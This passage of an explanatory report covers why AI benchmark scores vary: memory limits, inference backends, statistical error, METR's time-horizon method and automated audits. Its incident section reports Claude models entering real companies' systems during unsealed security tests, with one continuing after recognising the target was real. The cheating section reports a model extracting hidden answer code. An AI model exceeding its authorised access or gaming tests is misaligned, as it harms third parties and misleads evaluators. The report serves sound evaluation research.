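9. The rule for repeating failed requests, the number of attempts at each task, and how the scaffold chose between them.
10. The code that extracted and graded answers, or the judge model with its prompt and settings.
11. The treatment of empty, unreadable and failed attempts, and the formula for the final score.
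12. The hardware available for each task.

The evaluator should also save the model's raw outputs. Others can then try a different extraction or scoring rule without paying for another run, although changing the prompt or temperature requires new outputs.

Someone who follows a complete list of settings could still easily get a score several points higher or lower than the original. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points.

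## Machines, model servers and test environments

Two evaluators can use the same prompts, scaffold and limits and still test a model differently because they use different machines. In each test, one machine runs the code that the agent writes, and another, often owned by a different company, runs the model. Evaluators sometimes overestimate how much they know about these machines.

### Two limits on memory

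A machine that runs tests usually holds many containers at once and divides its memory among them using two numbers. The guaranteed allocation is the memory the machine reserves for a container in advance. The kill threshold is the memory use at which the machine shuts the container down.

Suppose an agent's program normally uses 1.8 gigabytes of memory but briefly needs 2.3 while it unpacks a library. If the guaranteed allocation and the kill threshold are both 2 gigabytes, the machine kills the container and the attempt fails. If the allocation is 2 and the threshold is 6, the program keeps running. A benchmark that recommends only "2 gigabytes" permits either arrangement.

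Anthropic had this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, then the current version of a benchmark in which agents work through a computer's command line. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. The benchmark's makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic followed the recommendations, but its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

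Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to the two numbers. Anthropic's system set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in usage killed the container. The leaderboard ran on a service that let containers temporarily exceed the recommendation.

To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no cap. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The table shows three of the settings.

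| Upper limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the recommendation | 5.8% | — |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

### When extra memory changes the test

Increasing memory up to about three times the recommended amount mainly made the test more reliable. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about 2, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed in the strict setting would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution.

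Beyond that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell. Removing the cap cut infrastructure errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must come from attempts that would have failed under the lower limit without crashing. The extra memory made the tasks easier because agents could install large libraries or run test suites that they couldn't before.

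In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation uses up the container's memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes far less memory.

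Tight and generous limits both test useful abilities. A tight limit favours agents that use resources sparingly, while agents that make good use of whatever is available do better under a generous one. If one company tests its model under a tight limit and a competitor uses a generous one, their scores don't measure quite the same ability.

The resource limit could also change how models rank, even if it is the same for all of them, because they behave differently. Anthropic does not report a case of this. It repeated the experiment with several of its own models and found that extra resources helped all of them, by varying amounts. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies.

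The effect also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic attempted 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at every memory setting, up to five times the baseline. Scores rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points in total. A smaller effect makes sense because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. Anthropic gives no significance test for this result.

### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both numbers for each task, far enough apart to tolerate a spike but close enough to keep the task equally hard. Its experiment suggests the following procedure:

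1. Estimate what each task needs and make that the guaranteed allocation.
2. Run the whole benchmark with the kill threshold equal to the allocation, then at several multiples of it, and finally with no threshold. Keep the model, harness and tasks the same.
3. At each setting, count infrastructure errors separately from the model's own failures.
4. Choose a threshold at which infrastructure errors have fallen sharply but the score is still within noise of the score in the strict setting.
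5. Publish both numbers for each task, the multiplier, and the way the evaluator's system enforces them.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this led Anthropic to a threshold of three times the recommendation. Other benchmarks will need a different multiplier.

The fourth step is easy to misuse. A small experiment has so much noise that almost any threshold would pass. Even in Anthropic's experiment, the score at the chosen threshold was about 2 points higher than in the strict setting, and the top models on a leaderboard are often no further apart than that. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and then do enough runs to detect a difference that large.

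Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It based this figure on the roughly 2-point spread across moderate memory settings and the ordinary uncertainty from a limited number of tasks. The rule is sensible, but it comes mostly from one benchmark and one company's models. A 3-point threshold is also too low for comparing a strict setup with an unlimited one, where the gap was 6 points.

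Anthropic measured the effect of memory, but processor speed, network bandwidth and the number of tests running at once can also affect results, especially when a task has a time limit. Anthropic's staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many customers are using it, though they haven't measured this formally. Outside evaluators usually can't reserve machines for their tests as a developer can, so Anthropic suggests spreading runs over several days and times of day.

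### Same weights, different scores

A model's response speed varies with the time of day. The inference backend, the software and hardware that compute the model's outputs, can also affect the content of its replies.

This is easiest to study with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights but needs a program to run the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 programs and services that run such models. They ran five models, with 4 to 30 billion weights each, on five popular programs and on Hugging Face's transformers library, which they used as the reference.

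They kept the prompts, the numerical precision and the graphics chip the same. The programs processed one request at a time and were set to choose the most probable token at every step, so random sampling could not explain the differences. The researchers gave each model four benchmarks, which made 20 combinations. These are some of them:

| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
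|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.9% (Ollama) | 78.5% (transformers) | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.3% (Ollama) | 84.5% (LMDeploy) | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.3% (Ollama) | 35.9% (LMDeploy) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA Diamond | 34.8% (vLLM) | 38.9% (llama.cpp) | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | GSM8K | 91.7% (vLLM) | 91.8% (Ollama) | 0.1 |

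The 16.6-point difference is the largest in the study. Across all 20 combinations, the median difference between the best and worst program was 3.3 points. No program was consistently best, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by picking a good one.

The programs produced the same ranking as the reference library in 19 of 20 comparisons, because most of the models' scores were far apart. The exception was GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points with the reference library and trailed it by 0.5 points, or one question out of 198, with LMDeploy.

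A model can also get similar scores with two programs while giving different answers. If one program turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones, the score stays the same. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of GSM8K questions, while its score fell by 16.6 points.

### Hidden defaults

Pape and colleagues then changed one feature at a time to see what caused the differences. Ollama, which scored lowest where the gaps were largest, was altering the task in two ways.

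It added a beginning-of-text marker to every prompt, even though the researchers had formatted the prompts themselves and configured it not to change them. When they removed the marker, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. LMDeploy also added a marker for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%, almost the same as the reference.

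Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This can keep a chatbot from repeating itself, but a model working through a calculation often has to write the same number several times. Switching the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points.

The two gains add up to 19 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the two faults must overlap. They probably account for most of the study's largest difference. The researchers say they held the decoding settings constant, but the repetition penalty is a decoding setting, and it varied. The headline figure is therefore better evidence of what happens when researchers miss a default than of any unavoidable difference between programs. It is still realistic, since these researchers were looking for such differences and many evaluators aren't.

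### Rounding errors

Some differences remain after an evaluator has matched every setting, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. The models in this study ran in a 16-bit format that can represent only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which the computer rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 has the same result. If the computer adds the two 1s first and then adds their sum to 2,048, it gets 2,050.

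A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and each program that runs the model arranges them differently to save time. The resulting rounding errors are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny error can decide which one the model writes. The rest of the reply can then change too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. This is more likely when a model reasons at length, because it writes more tokens.

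Several common ways of speeding up a model have this effect. Many programs save the calculations they make for the start of a prompt and reuse them, which changes how they group the remaining work. Switching off this reuse for the DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond raised its score by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp. When two tokens are exactly tied, the reference library always picks the one with the lower number in the model's vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which of several parallel calculations finishes first. Pape and colleagues found no such feature that consistently raised or lowered scores.

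Batching is another source of variation. A busy server processes requests in groups, and the group's size affects how the server divides up the arithmetic, so the reply to one request can depend on what other users are sending. When the researchers processed four requests at a time, the GSM8K scores from vLLM and SGLang moved by at most 0.4 points. A commercial service may handle much larger groups, which the study did not test.

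The choice of program also affects safety tests. On a test of harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model's failure rate differed by 8.9 points between programs. A developer could test a model with one program and release it with another that makes the model easier to misuse.

### How much of the variation comes from the backend

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the backend's effect from those of random sampling and default settings. They tested three models with about a billion weights each, using five programs and six benchmarks on a single consumer graphics card. Some of the programs are wrappers around others, which helps locate the source of a difference.

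The researchers ran each combination in four modes. The strictest mode always chose the most probable token. Another allowed random sampling but gave every program the same settings. A third fixed only the maximum length of the reply, and the last left each program's defaults in place. For each model and benchmark, they calculated how much the scores varied between programs, and then averaged the results:

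| Mode | Variance between programs |
|---|---|
| Most probable token, matched settings | 0.00074 |
| Random sampling, matched settings | 0.00112 |
| Random sampling, only the length matched | 0.00118 |
| Each program's defaults | 0.00190 |

The first figure is 39% of the last, so the researchers attribute roughly 39% of the variance a user would see with default settings to the backend. The other 61% comes from sampling and from defaults that an evaluator could match. For example, vLLM stops after 16 tokens by default, whereas Ollama has no limit.

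This 39% is a share of the variation between programs, not of all variation in benchmark scores. Masoudian and colleagues also warn that their method adds up the causes in sequence, although the causes may interact. The "backend" category is also broad. LangChain, a wrapper, used exactly the same weights and calculations as the reference but changed the prompt, which moved Llama's results by an average of 4.9 points. Ollama needed a converted copy of the weights. An evaluator who checked the final prompt sent to the model could eliminate some of the 39%.

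The effect also depended heavily on the model. Of the 16 combinations of program and mode compared with the reference, 14 changed the verdict on more than 5% of MMLU questions for Llama, but only 4 did so for Gemma. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict results for another, and neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on commercial models, because they can't choose the program that runs those models.

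### How often papers name the backend

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 to find out whether researchers report what they used. They used a language model to identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run an open-weight text model themselves. Three quarters of these linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, only 36% named the backend.

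Of the 6,098 links that led directly to GitHub, 460 led to a repository that had disappeared or contained no code, and another 1,778 led to code with no list of the software it needed. In all, 1,717 papers, or 19% of the total, did not name the backend and had either no code or only a dead or empty repository, so readers have almost no way to identify the backend. Even the papers that list their software may not give the version used.

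The researchers want evaluators to report the date, the hardware, the program or service that ran the model, the program's version, the precision of the weights and any features that speed up the calculations. Evaluators who use a commercial service should also report any identifier it gives for its current configuration. Publishing the result for every question helps too, because it reveals changes that cancel out in the total. Evaluators should choose the backend before they see any scores, so that they can't try several and keep the one that scores best.

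### The open connection

Evaluators also make assumptions about what the test machine can reach. In cybersecurity tests, a model often has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The simulation has to be sealed off from the internet, because an agent told to attack whatever it finds may otherwise attack a real system.

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

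The tests used environments from Irregular, a security company that builds them for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection. Anthropic does not explain what each had expected the other to do.

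The earliest incidents happened in April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity either, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, in a review that started on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The next day it identified all three incidents, in which its models had used a connection that was already open rather than breaking through a barrier as OpenAI's had. It informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

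OpenAI says Irregular told it two days later that OpenAI models had also reached the public internet from a misconfigured test. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face may therefore have led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of a separate incident involving its own models.

### One contractor, several laboratories

Meta confirmed a case in early August. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular also works with Google DeepMind, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

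A shared contractor makes these companies' tests less independent than a reader would assume, given that the companies compete and publish separate safety assessments. If any one test environment has a 5% chance of being left open to the internet, and three laboratories each build their own, the chance that all three are open is about 1 in 8,000. If all three depend on the same environment, it is 1 in 20. Faults that only affect scores are shared too. If a contractor's simulated target stops responding, every client will conclude that its model is bad at attacking that target.

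Something like this may have happened in two of Anthropic's three incidents, where the model went looking on the internet after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. If the target was broken, those runs were already poor measurements before they became security incidents. Anthropic's account does not cover the effect on its scores.

Outsiders still don't know how far the problem spread. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and said only that there were "no current open issues". It later published its findings, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that they added nothing to earlier disclosures and omitted the total number of incidents.

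By September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million records and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the same partner had built all four. The July review had already found three incidents, each in a different evaluation, so the much larger search added little. This suggests that the fault was confined to that partner, provided that the search could recognise every case.

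### Checking that a test is sealed

A recommended amount of memory has no effect until a machine enforces it, and ruling out internet access in a prompt doesn't disconnect the network. In this case the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic also could not depend on the models to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that the system was not real. A newer research model stopped, but only after gaining access. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the open connection, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real.

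Anthropic says the companies could have caught the fault earlier by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs while they ran, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers, and it was discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Irregular told Martin that it was writing a guide to running such tests safely.

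Testing the connection in advance probably gives the most benefit for the effort. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A short program that tries to contact an outside address from inside the container would have revealed the open connection on the first day, whether or not a model ever used it.

A machine can pass that test and lose its isolation later if somebody changes a setting. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and logging every attempted connection. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had similar monitoring during a separate incident with OpenAI's models. Its system detected unusual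 data transfers on 28 July, and OpenAI says the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

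## From passes and failures to a published number

After the runs, the evaluator has a list of passes and failures. The simplest summary is the share of passes, but that share would have been different with other tasks of the same kind, or with a second run on the same tasks. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers estimate this uncertainty, so readers usually have to estimate it themselves.

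### The error in a pass rate

If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a model that passes 70% of 500 tasks, it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from 66% to 74%. With only 66 tasks, the standard error is 5.6 points and the interval runs from 59% to 81%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

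The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample and unrelated to one another. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 software projects, and a model that handles one project's code well will tend to pass many of its tasks, so the true error is probably larger than 2.0 points.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Most published scores on agent benchmarks come from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

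The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored from 31.6% to 37.0% in the same scaffold with the same settings. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The variation persisted at temperature zero, which is expected because the programs that run models introduce rounding errors. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

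The standard error of a single run already includes this variation. For DeepSWE-preview, with an average score of 34.4%, the formula gives 2.1 points. Variances add, so if 1.5 points come from the run, another 1.5 come from the choice of tasks (1.5² + 1.5² is about 2.1²). Averaging ten runs would reduce the total to about 1.6 points, but reducing it below 1.5 would require more tasks, no matter how many runs were averaged.

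Repeated runs also allow more than one kind of score. DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Its chance of passing a task at least once in five attempts was 52.9%, which might matter to someone who can check the results and try again. Its chance of passing all five times was 15.5%, which would matter to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

### When a two-point lead means something

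Suppose two agents are equally good and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so one agent will lead by two points or more in about a third of single-run comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability takes 36 runs of each, and a five-point difference takes two.

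Nine runs can establish that one agent is better than another on these 500 tasks. It is harder to tell whether that agent would also be better on similar tasks, and comparing the two agents task by task gives a more precise answer than comparing their averages.

For example, agent A passes 360 of 500 tasks (72%) and agent B passes 350 (70%). If the agents had attempted different tasks, the standard error of A's lead would be 2.9 points. But they attempted the same ones, and the tasks that both passed or both failed don't contribute to the lead. Let b be the number of tasks that only A passed and c the number that only B passed:

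standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The same two-point lead can be noise or fairly good evidence, as these invented cases show:

| Only A passed | Only B passed | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 2.0 points | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | 1.8 |
| 14 | 4 | 0.8 points | 2.4 |

By the usual convention, a lead counts as statistically significant when it is about twice its standard error, so only the last case qualifies.

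If an agent's score on a 500-task benchmark has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two runs of it should have different results on about 110 tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on a 300-task version of SWE-bench, all scoring between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent passed 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so the runs often passed different tasks despite their similar scores. When comparing agents, it helps to run each one several times and compare their success rates on each task.

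When METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, it compared the results for OpenAI's o3 in the two systems. The confidence intervals on METR's overall measure overlapped almost completely, but o3 did significantly better in the old software when METR compared the results task by task.

None of these calculations accounts for errors caused by a judge model that is too strict or a container with too little memory, because such faults can push the score of every run in the same direction.

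### How METR turns passes into hours

A pass rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the benchmark's makers made the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed a different measure, the 50% time horizon. METR timed skilled people on each task, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six take a person seconds, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits this curve to the results:

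P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Solving for the task length at any other success rate p gives

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, 1/p − 1 is ¼. An invented model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon of 120 × ¼ = 30 minutes. A second invented model with the same h but β = 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 120 × (¼)² = 7.5 minutes. Both would appear at the same height on METR's best-known chart, although the second is much less reliable on short tasks.

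METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Similar tasks form families, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws new samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

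People often misread the unit too. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish much faster. It doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, or that someone can safely hand over any shorter task. The 80% horizon is also less independent than it looks, because it is calculated from the same two numbers. METR acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

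### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when fitting h and β, so it did not find their most probable values. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Here it made every curve a little too shallow.

For a strong model, a curve that is too shallow exaggerates the horizon. If a model succeeds on 90% of 30-minute tasks, a curve through that point with β = 1 falls to 50% at 270 minutes, but one with β = 0.8 doesn't reach 50% until 468 minutes. When the suite has few longer tasks, there is little data to correct the estimate.

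Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, although some of their 80% horizons changed more. METR explained the mistake in a long analysis of its other assumptions, many of which mattered more.

### The shape of the curve

Models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few odd failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which is at least awkward, since the model's record had improved.

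METR then tried about a dozen other curves and methods. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To see which fitted best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same β for every model gave the best predictions.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, started from that version. The two Berkeley statisticians questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship:

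ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own α for its ability, while all models share β and the function f. METR uses a straight line for f. The alternative is a curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curved fits also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

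The flat stretch may arise partly because people spend much of their time on short tasks doing things that have little to do with the task's difficulty. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Which tasks, and how long they take people

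METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and estimates that a different selection could often double or halve a recent horizon. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With old models lower and new ones higher, the trend since 2023 became steeper, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the software had much less effect.

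A handful of tasks can greatly change the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

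The human times are uncertain as well. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. METR calculated that a single person's time is within a factor of about three of the true value in 80% of cases, and an estimate is within a factor of four.

Errors like these don't simply cancel out, because the largest values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be too large. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. It also added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower. METR warns against relying on that figure, because adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect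 and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR says the human times are the part of the analysis it is least sure about.

Most of these alternatives stay inside the published confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide.

### What to do with cheating

METR's list in March did not include cheating, which three months later mattered more than anything on the list. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

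| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success treats finding a bug as the skill being tested. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

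METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

### The critics, and METR's answers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times are too poor to support any conclusion. For the 2025 paper, METR had about three successful attempts per task in the main part of its suite, by engineers it recruited mostly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, and only the fastest on each task earned the bonus for speed. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had recruited.

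The hourly pay may well have slowed people down, though Witkin has no measurement of how much. The gap of 5 to 18 times is harder to interpret, because METR's engineers already knew the code and an AI model new to it lacks that knowledge. The recruits' times therefore seem a fair standard for a model new to the code, but a poor guide to whether the model could replace the engineer who maintains it.

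METR did not comment on the article before publication, but one of the horizon paper's main authors discusses several of the same weaknesses in a list of common misreadings. The author agrees that the best engineers would be faster and says that the rate of growth mattered, not the exact horizon of any one model. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length should hardly change the doubling time.

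Witkin answers that the errors could distort the trend if specialists would cut the time for long tasks far more than for short ones. The METR author concedes a version of this, saying that most long tasks have no measured times, so a consistent error in the estimates could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

An independent reanalysis supports METR on the trend and the critics on the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Some errors also work in the opposite direction from those Witkin raised. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, and accounting for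 them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Witkin also suspects contamination, because many of the tasks or their solutions are public. METR's comparison with private tasks suggests that contamination has little effect on most models. But Witkin counts more tasks as exposed than METR does, so METR may not have removed every exposed task.

METR has done least to answer the objection that its tasks are too tidy. A program has to be able to grade them, and they involve no colleagues and few irreversible mistakes. Witkin points out that in the 2025 paper, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizons with records of real work at AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23%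 in March. A horizon of 11 hours suggests a success rate well over half. The horizon and OpenAI's figure come from different tasks and different ways of estimating time, so they don't give the exact size of the gap. OpenAI's success rate also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming, which makes any single horizon for "research" doubtful.

METR accepts much of this. It had already found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a longer full title, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*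 (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

### What outsiders could check

This debate is unusually specific because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which are linked from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The data includes the result of each attempt and the human time for each task, so Nguyen and Fithian could fit new curves for 26 AI models without running any of them. METR also labels which human times are estimates, which helps critics find the weak points.

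About 85% of the tasks are private, which helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking whether the instructions are clear, the grader is fair or an eight-hour estimate is plausible. Even METR can't always run old models on new tasks. In January it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

More detail about the people METR timed would also help. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

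METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

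## Automated audits and the reading of run records

METR could count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts only because it had records of what the model did. Reading such records and checking tasks both take skilled people a long time. In 2026, researchers began giving much of this work to AI models, as OpenAI did when it reviewed SWE-Bench Pro and Epoch AI did when it reviewed FrontierMath. The largest project of this kind reports that a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks have a major issue.

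### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The user supplies the name and web address of a benchmark, and ABA proceeds as follows:

1. An agent called the evidence collector downloads the benchmark's code and data, and its paper if it can find one.
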